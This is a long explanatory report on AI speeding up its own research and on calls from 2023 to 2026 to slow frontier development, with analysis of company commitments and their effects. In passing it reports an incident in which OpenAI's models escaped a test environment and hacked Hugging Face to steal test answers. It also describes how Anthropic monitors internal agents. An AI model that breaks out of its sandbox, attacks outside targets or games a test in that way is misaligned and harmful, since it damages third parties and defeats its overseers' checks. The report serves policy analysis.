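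These problems also affect the economic model of the loop, because its figure of 9% per index point comes from reported gains. If engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, the loop is weaker than it is in the model.

### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra calls METR's assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because their work is only one input to progress.

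Suppose a normal year brings ten points of progress, five from more training compute and five from better methods. If compute still contributes five, doubling progress to 20 points requires 15 from better methods, three times as much as before. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times and widens the range to 2 to 3 because of uncertainty.

Cotra's model of research resembles Tadepalli's but gives equal weight to labour and compute for experiments, so progress in methods is proportional to the square root of each. With the same compute, doubling progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises her estimate from this range to about ten times, because Anthropic has already used up the easier ideas and the human workforce is growing no faster than before. She notes that ten is surprisingly close to the 12 in the staff polls.

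If AI already makes researchers ten times as fast, better models will presumably speed them up further. Cotra concludes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. In the extreme case, progress would grow hyperbolically. Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old pace in the last year, and if each further step of that size took half as long as the one before, infinitely many steps would fit into the next 12 months. If each step instead took 87% as long as the one before, as in the compounding case at the start of this section, those steps would take another six and a half years.

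The result therefore depends on how quickly the steps shorten, and a single doubling of the pace is little evidence of that. AECI's growth rate seems to have risen once, around October 2025. If it stayed at the new rate, progress would continue to be fast, but without runaway acceleration. Cotra's own argument gives a reason to expect the pace to level off, since AI has to help more and more just to maintain a doubled rate as ideas become harder to find.

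The tenfold figure is also very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table shows the calculation above for other values of that estimate, with AI as the only cause and no adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall pace | Pace of better methods | Labour required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

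METR would not be surprised if any of the last three rows were correct. Those rows range from a useful set of tools to a research staff 25 times as fast. More compute for experiments would also lower the figures. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its earlier trend would have provided, doubling the pace would take 4.5 times the labour instead of nine times. The match with the staff polls is weak support, because the polls measure how fast people feel they are at their own tasks.

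Forecasters, however, have often guessed too low. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), eight experts and ten skilled forecasters put the chance of progress more than tripling in speed at about 20%, even if AI matched top human researchers on a range of AI research tasks by 2027. Mowshowitz also quotes Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

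Full automation of AI research would not guarantee superintelligence soon after. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI might become much better at AI research without improving as fast at other work. If the remaining ideas are hard enough to find, or experiments take enough compute, progress could slow even if AI did all the research. A superintelligence would also need abilities that software can't easily grade, and METR's finding doesn't cover those.

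The most direct evidence of a compounding loop would be algorithmic efficiency growing faster every year. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish that growth rate. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, but they are among the figures the company redacted.

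## Calls to slow AI development and what happened after them

Most of the 2026 calls to slow AI development stem from fear that AI will speed up its own development, but people were asking for a slowdown well before then, and their proposals differ. Some want a pause, which would stop a named activity for a set time. Some want a prohibition, which would forbid something until stated conditions are met. Others want a speed limit, which would let work continue but restrict how fast capabilities may rise. Still others want governments to regulate AI through rules, such as safety tests, that may or may not change the pace.

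### What each call asked for

The best-known early call, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came out on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. Under the proposal, governments would impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. Other AI work could continue.

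The letter has 31,810 signatures. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, listed the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among the letter's supporters. The signers cited OpenAI's statement that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit the growth of compute for new models, and wrote, "That point is now."

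The Future of Life Institute released a second statement on 22 October 2025, this time calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The institute soon reported almost 65,000 signatures, and the count later passed 134,000.

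Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only required adequate safety measures first. That is a generous reading of a text that uses the word "prohibition", but the prohibition is conditional and would let developers build much stronger models short of superintelligence. The statement doesn't explain who would judge whether scientists agreed.

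The institute also published a US poll in which 64% of people thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, took this to mean that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but someone can want regulation and still want their country to develop it first.

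Anthropic's requests in 2026 began with regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that qualified third parties be required to test models above a compute threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed. He compared this to US aircraft certification. Such rules would delay the release of a dangerous model, but a developer whose models passed quickly would not have to slow down. In June, Anthropic also became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

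Similarly, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

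By the end of the first day, *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Nearly half (533) worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Still, the named signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement as companies.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which its models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to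 a test.

The essay proposes a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed to doing this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The essay gives no figure for the limits and rules out halting training or technical progress.

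Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense" because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had little to study during it. He now believes that even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing development.

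In November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It lists speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement separately from pacing the frontier as a whole. A developer could therefore break the limits on self-improvement by handing its research over to AI, even if its models were improving slowly.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made his appeal at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November. He urged countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common testing approaches, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges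 Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The next day he asked the Security Council for common methods to evaluate and verify risks.

Guterres was asking for regulation, and he stressed that the aim was "not to stop innovation". But he also said that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety", which would limit the pace of development if countries wrote it into the framework. He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue the request.

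The five calls would have had very different immediate effects even if everyone had complied.

| Call | Type | What full compliance would slow at once |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Pause | Training of models stronger than GPT-4, for at least six months |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibition | Nothing, unless a developer was about to build superintelligence |
| Employee statement, July 2026 | Request for government support | Nothing |
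| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Speed limit | Capability gains at the frontier companies that agreed to it |
| Guterres's appeal, November 2026 | Request for regulation | Nothing until countries agree on a framework |

### The case against slowing down

The most common objection to slowing down is that whoever does so will lose to someone who doesn't. Axios described the AI companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each value racing alone at 4, both slowing down at 3, both racing at 2 and slowing down alone at 1. Whatever the other does, each gains a point by racing (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1). So both race and end up with 2, although both would have got 3 by slowing down.

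The same reasoning applies to the US and China. President Donald Trump has repeatedly warned that international governance of AI could hold the US back in its race with China (Hürriyet Daily News, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026). Amodei accepts much of this argument. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes slowing down somewhat while keeping chips away from China. Mowshowitz agrees that the US has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

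The compute figures partly support this objection. Since 2022, the US has received about seven times as much AI compute as China. If American compute stopped growing while China's grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for new chips worldwide, China would need about two years to catch up. However, a lead in models could disappear sooner than a lead in chips, because methods leak and rivals copy them. The objection is therefore much stronger against a long halt than against a delay of a few months.

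Companies and countries would have less to fear from slowing down if they could check that their rivals were doing the same. In the example above, racing alone is worth 4 only until the other developer notices. But the employees wrote that the world lacks the tools for this, and outsiders can't easily tell what a data centre is computing. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to solve the problem inside companies, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's own staff. The evaluators would not help with a Chinese developer unless China agreed to let them in. Developers could also game limits on a measurement such as pretraining loss.

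Slowing AI development would also delay its benefits, which its developers expect to be large. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay will result in many deaths that AI would have prevented.

Slowing the development of frontier models would not take away existing ones, which people are still learning to use. The 2023 letter made this point when it proposed a long "AI summer" in which society enjoyed what it already had. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, drew a similar distinction at the Barbados summit, saying that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but that its spread needed to speed up, especially in the global South.

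Other opponents doubt that the danger is great enough to justify such measures. Trump played down the risk in September (CNA, *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down*, 2026). The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to develop AI at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), even though Meta's chief scientist signed the employee statement.

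Both sides can cite the Hugging Face incident. It showed that AI agents would attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. But nobody was hurt, and Amodei himself calls the economic damage minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. That is one person's forecast, and a sceptic can reject it without disputing any facts about the incident.

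Some critics think AI is dangerous but distrust the people proposing the limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A limit on everyone's progress would make it harder for rivals to overtake Anthropic, so it might gain from the slowdown it recommends. This is a good reason to have someone other than the companies set the limit, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic's effort to stay in front draws other companies into the race.

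### Trump's rejection of regulation

Trump's opposition matters more than the other critics' because most frontier developers are American. At the UN in September he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

Trump returned to the subject on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management. Bloomberg quoted his next remark as "we oppose any form of robust regulation", in a report carried by Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). AFP's report, carried by Hürriyet Daily News, has "globalist regulation" instead.

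The difference is important, since a president who opposes only globalist regulation could still sign a strict American law. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House press pool reports, also has "robust". In both versions he went on to oppose "anything to control and stifle" the technology, so a legal speed limit seems unlikely to win his support whichever word he used. (He calls all AI "super intelligence", so he was not responding specifically to the 2025 statement.)

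His administration has intervened more than the speech suggests. Nolan reported that in the summer of 2026 export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another. But these measures restricted access to finished models rather than work on new ones.

China's president, Xi Jinping, called at the same summit for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But he also urged the region's economies to use more AI and described it as an engine of growth. His remarks leave more room than Trump's for an agreement on safety, but they give no more sign that he wants to slow AI development.

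### Spending and capabilities before and after

If a call slowed AI development, growth afterwards should be lower than it would otherwise have been. The simplest test compares growth over equal periods before and after the call. Capital spending and the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are useful measures because spending is an early input to AI development and the score reflects the resulting capabilities.

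For the 2023 letter, the test uses annual spending from 2020 to 2024. According to company accounts and earnings statements, the combined capex of Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was about $59 billion in 2020, $71 billion in 2021 and $92 billion in 2022, then rose to $101 billion in 2023 and $168 billion in 2024. For the 2025 statement, the test uses the third quarters of 2024, 2025 and 2026 to cover the year before and the year after. The ECI rows use the highest scores published by each date.

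| Call | Measure | Length of each period | Change before | Change after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Capex, three companies | 1 year | +30% | +10% |
| March 2023 | Capex, three companies | 2 years | +56% | +83% |
| March 2023 | Record ECI score | 15 months | about +20 points | +4 points |
| October 2025 | Capex, four companies | 1 year | +76% | +84% |
| October 2025 | Record ECI score | 8 months | +7 points | +12.5 points |

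Over the shorter periods, the 2023 letter looks very successful. Spending growth fell by two-thirds and gains on the index by about four-fifths. A pause on models stronger than GPT-4 would have produced this kind of plateau on the index.

Both changes have better explanations than the letter. Meta had already cut its 2023 spending plans in February, several weeks before the letter. Sales of AI chips also surged that year, so AI developers were getting far more compute even though total capex barely rose. The record score on the index hardly rose while competitors were catching up with GPT-4, and the 20-point gain before the letter is partly based on old scores that are very uncertain.

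Comparing two years on each side of the letter reverses the result for spending. Capex grew faster after the letter than before it, because the AI boom reached these companies' budgets in earnest in 2024. A delayed effect of the letter could hardly explain the faster growth, so the letter didn't prevent the boom.

After the 2025 statement, both measures grew faster. Spending growth still increased, but by less, if Amazon's spending outside its cloud business is excluded. The speedup on the index is probably smaller than it looks, because a single release just inside or outside an eight-month period can move the total by several points. Over longer periods, the record rose at a fairly steady pace.

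The statement called on developers not to build superintelligence, and a company could spend 84% more on data centres without doing so. The test can therefore show that spending and capabilities kept growing quickly after people called for caution, but not whether developers defied a prohibition on something that doesn't exist yet.

### What would have happened without the calls

A before-and-after comparison can rule out a large, sudden drop, but it can't show how fast development would have gone without the call. Suppose the four companies' quarterly capex would have doubled in the year after October 2025, from $114 billion to $228 billion, but they spent $210 billion instead because of the statement. The statement would have reduced spending by $18 billion in that quarter, yet growth would still have risen from 76% to 84%. If the statement had no effect and capex was going to reach $210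 billion anyway, the published figures would be the same.

The effect of the 2023 letter is hard to estimate without a comparison group of developers who had never heard of it. Such a group is hard to find because the calls to slow AI development were addressed to the whole field and widely reported. Chinese companies may have paid less attention to them, but they make a poor comparison because US export controls limited their access to chips over the same years.

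The timing of the calls also distorts the comparison. People tend to write open letters when AI has just made an alarming leap, as it had with GPT-4. Progress often slows after an unusually large leap, with or without a letter, so people can credit the call with a slowdown it didn't cause. If a call comes early in a boom, growth will probably keep rising for a while, so even a call that restrained it somewhat will seem to have failed.

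Small effects would be undetectable in any case. Epoch AI's estimate of average capex growth is uncertain by about six percentage points either way, which is too imprecise to detect a drop of three or four points after a call to slow down. Even a pause that everyone obeyed might be hard to detect in some data. The compute used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a six-month delay would make the largest run on a given date smaller by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of 5). Outside estimates of a single model's training compute can be wrong by nearly that much.

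### Why the latest calls are too recent to test

The latest capex figures run to 30 September 2026, 18 days after Amodei's first essay and almost eight weeks before Guterres's appeal. Applying the test used for the 2025 statement to the essay would require results for the third quarter of 2027, which the companies will publish that October. Guterres gave countries until late 2027 just to develop a framework, so his appeal could take even longer to affect any developer.

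Spending is also slow to respond, because much of what companies spent in late 2026 went on projects they had started before the essay. A developer that took Amodei's advice in September might train its next model more slowly while its data centre spending continued to rise. Many of the models released that autumn were probably already in training when he published the essay.

Even in late 2027, it will be hard to separate the effects of these calls. The employee statement, Amodei's two essays and Guterres's appeal all came within about four months, so the periods after them overlap almost completely. A slowdown in 2027 could result from any of them, from a shortage of memory chips or from investors losing patience. For now, direct evidence has to come from decisions that companies have explained, such as Anthropic's delay to its next model.

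## What companies promised and what they did

One way to judge whether a company meant to slow down is to compare its promises with the people, compute and time it gave up to keep them. We can't tell from its capital spending or benchmark scores.

### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), gave the project four years and 20% of the compute the company had secured by then.

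Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, reported that it never came close to receiving the 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the amount would soon have been a small share of its compute, because it covered only compute secured by mid-2023. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. A fifth of that is 20,000, just over 1% of the 1.7 million it had two years later. At $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 chips cost about $350 million a year, or 5% of what OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. "Secured" may also have included contracts for chips that arrived later, which would make the promised amount larger.

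### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures, whatever other developers did. But Anthropic itself judged whether its safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. TIME reported that under the new policy the company would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

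The new condition makes a long slowdown unlikely. If every developer adopted the same rule, only the leader would have to slow down, and only until a rival overtook it. The old rule's weakness was that a company that kept it might have had to stop for years while less careful developers continued.

Anthropic may now meet the first condition. Its Claude Fable 5.2 set the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November with 174 points, according to Globaia. However, Epoch has refitted the index since September, so this score isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, and one release can't establish a new trend. The second condition is harder to judge. METR and Anthropic both rated the July models low-risk, but neither assessment covers the models released since.

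### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

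The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

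None of these terms limits the pace of development. A company could hire auditors, set up a safety team and report every incident while making its training runs ten times as large. The commitments could still help a later agreement on pace, because auditors already working inside a company could check whether it was keeping to a limit.

Anthropic acted on the part about evaluators before the deadline. In October it began giving a METR team access similar to what its own employees have. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Under its rules, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

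Anthropic has been less open in other cases. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The report appeared on 9 September, three days before Amodei called for slower progress and outside evaluators.

A committee of the British Parliament later asked about the passages Anthropic had removed from METR's report. Pip White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic would not share the unredacted version. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

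### Safety's share of compute, money and staff

Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks. He gave no number, but the company estimated that this work used about 6% of its R&D compute in one week of July.

Both statements can be true. The 6% excludes work that helps capabilities as much as safety, so Globaia calls it a low count. The figure also measures only compute. A safety researcher who reads transcripts or studies a finished model needs far fewer chips than a researcher who trains new models, so safety's share of staff is probably higher than its share of compute.

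R&D took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, and serving users took the rest. If that split still held in July, safety's 6% share of R&D compute was about 3.6% of the company's total compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. At the same shares, about $360 million of that went to safety and $5.6 billion to other R&D, or roughly $16 on other R&D for every dollar on safety.

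That $360 million covers one developer's running costs, so comparing it with what the four hyperscalers, all much larger companies, spend on buildings and equipment would make safety spending look misleadingly small.

| Estimate | What it counts | Share of a comparable total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 promise, if kept | A fifth of the compute secured by mid-2023 | About 5% of compute spending in 2024; about 1% of its chips at the end of 2025 |
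| Anthropic, one week of July 2026 | Compute for work that helps safety more than capabilities | 6% of R&D compute; about 3.6% of all compute |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | More than 100 technical employees moved to safety and security | Unknown without the size of their old teams |

Figures for the whole field are rougher. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, about 600 of them in technical work. That estimate is more than a year old and depends on who qualifies as a safety researcher. Other developers have not published compute figures like Anthropic's, so nobody can say whether 6% is high or low for the industry.

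Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the 6% either. When Anthropic published the figure, it said that embedded evaluators would monitor key metrics such as the three in its post, which included compute allocation. No more than seven weeks later, it dropped METR's planned check of how it split compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic had not promised that METR in particular would do this monitoring by a set date, but the check was the only one that would have tested its best-known figure for how much compute goes to safety.

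The amount of work to oversee is also growing. In August, about 30,000 AI agents at a time did research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Monitoring software flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reached a human reviewer. Other software sorts the flagged transcripts and passes on the most serious, so the company's oversight depends heavily on how well that software works. The small number of transcripts reviewed by humans doesn't by itself mean that dangerous behaviour goes unnoticed.

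### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

Amodei set out Anthropic's most concrete steps to slow down in his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) gives the fullest account of them.

| Measure | What it holds back | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next frontier model moves from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks | The next generation of models | Smaller-scale research |
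| A 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier | Use of that model for capabilities research | Capabilities research with older models |
| A pause in general releases until misuse classifiers improve | Public access to new frontier models | Internal development and sales of existing models |
| Limits on one frontier model inside the company until further testing | Full internal use of that model | Internal use of other models |
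| More than 100 technical employees move to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | Work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference | The rest of those teams' work |

Misuse classifiers are programs that detect and block dangerous requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack. Anthropic said the pretraining delay would give it time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. No incident prompted the delay, and the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

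The release pause reported in Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, does the least to slow development. Anthropic's researchers can go on improving new models while the public has no access to them. If the pause lasts, it could also make progress look slower than it is, because most public indices score only released models.

If the 100 people Anthropic moved made up a tenth of the teams they left, the 10% cut in research labour would slow software progress by 5.6%, according to Tadepalli's formula. Anthropic would lose about three weeks of progress over a year. The true figure depends on the size of the teams and on how much of the work AI agents can take over. Anthropic had already moved dozens of people from the same teams in earlier months.

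### How six weeks could become three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used its own model of AI development to estimate the effect of the six-week pretraining delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5–7% of its length. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

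The effect is small because research continues during the delay. Pretraining that begins in January can use methods Anthropic discovered in the meantime, so the new model should be better than one begun in November. Anthropic still loses six weeks of using the new model to help with research.

A much simpler calculation than the AI Futures Project's gives a sense of what the estimate assumes. If the new model would make research faster by a fraction s, then

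Delay to dangerous capabilities = 42 days × s ÷ (1 + s)

For example, if the new model makes research 20% faster, Anthropic misses research that would have taken 42 × 0.2 = 8.4 days at the old pace. Catching up at the new pace takes 8.4 ÷ 1.2 = 7 days.

| What the next model does | Delay to dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|
| Makes research 5–8% faster | 2–3 days |
| Makes research 20% faster | 7 days |
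| Makes research 50% faster | 14 days |
| Is itself the dangerous model, and gains nothing from starting later | 42 days |

The estimate of a two-to-three-day delay is therefore right only if the new model speeds up research by 5–8% over the previous one, which seems low. The economists cited earlier estimated that each point on the Epoch index makes researchers about 9% more productive. At that rate, a model five points better would make them 54% more productive. In Tadepalli's formula, that speeds up software progress by 27% and gives a delay of nine days. But Anthropic can keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning while it waits. If that closes half the gap, the delay falls to just under five days.

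The effect may be even smaller. Chips reserved for pretraining could run experiments instead. If they gave researchers 20% more compute for six weeks, the researchers would gain about three and a half days' worth of research by the same formula, enough to cancel the estimated delay. Tadepalli also argues that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, compared with METR's guess of about 80%. If he is right, going six weeks without a new model would slow research less.

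The estimate also depends on what rivals do. If OpenAI or Google is about to reach the same capabilities and doesn't slow down, Anthropic's delay won't change when those capabilities first appear. If other companies copy the delay, the effect will be larger.

The forecasts behind the AI Futures Project's model are uncertain too. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI in 2027 that could replace a company's entire human research staff. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted their model so that AI improves more slowly at judging whether research results matter in the real world. This moved the forecast date for AI that beats top experts at almost everything from June 2027 to February 2029. The estimated delay may vary less than the dates, because an error that shifts the forecasts with and without the delay equally doesn't change the difference between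 them. But the new assumption also changes how much each new model helps, so the evidence doesn't support an estimate precise to the day.

Amodei's account of the delay sounds very different. He wrote that smaller-scale research would recover "some (but far from all)" of it. He was probably referring to when the next model will be ready, which could easily slip by several weeks. The AI Futures Project was estimating when AI becomes dangerous, which may slip by less because faster progress can follow a late model. Two to three days is a reasonable central guess for that second delay, though about a week is also plausible. It would reach a full six weeks only if Anthropic learned almost nothing useful while it waited.

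### The 14-day wait

The shorter wait may have a larger effect because Anthropic would repeat it for each new frontier model. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

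Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the commitment inadequate and supposes that Claude might need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six waits would add 84 days if all research stopped during each one. But research continues with older models, so the real delay should be much shorter, as Gould and Bostock found.

Amodei's proposed law would set the wait at 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic adopted. Even a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months in the same model. In September, Amodei said an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. By these estimates, Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about a tenth of a year, and only if the company kept up the wait, which it calls an experiment for now.

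### Competition and investors

Competition explains much of the gap between these measures and the calls for a slowdown. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads by three months, a six-week delay would use up half its lead. A year's delay would probably put it behind several rivals, and its revised policy would then no longer require it to hold back.

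Rivalry between companies is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's broken promise of compute to its safety team, since OpenAI was clearly ahead in 2023. The team was competing with the company's own products and research for scarce chips. So such a promise is hard to keep even without a close rival, unless someone outside the company can check it.

Investor pressure is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of it. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market listing on 19 November, the largest on record, and its new shareholders presumably expect fast growth. Yet its shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day it announced it would delay training its latest model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). They had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

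One day's trading suggests that investors didn't see a six-week delay as a serious threat to profits, but it can't show what they think of slower development, and other news may have moved the price. They might react differently to a year's delay, particularly as Anthropic needs a great deal of revenue to pay for its compute.

### Antitrust risk

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a joint decision to delay new models could look like one. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. AP reported that the plaintiffs argue the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

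Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The legal risk helps explain why companies haven't agreed on a common speed limit, but not why each does so little alone. A company can delay its own model, move staff or spend more on safety without consulting a competitor. Governments could remove much of the risk by setting the limit themselves.

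### Staying at the frontier for the sake of safety

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's listing, the non-profit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cite the removal of the commitment to pause. Its signers, who numbered more than 1,000 within a week, included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The Next Web reported that they ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they don't all object to the same thing.

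Anthropic responds to such criticism with what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". The company tries to show that safe practices are compatible with commercial success, so that others adopt them. For example, Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He says those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few people have cited it.

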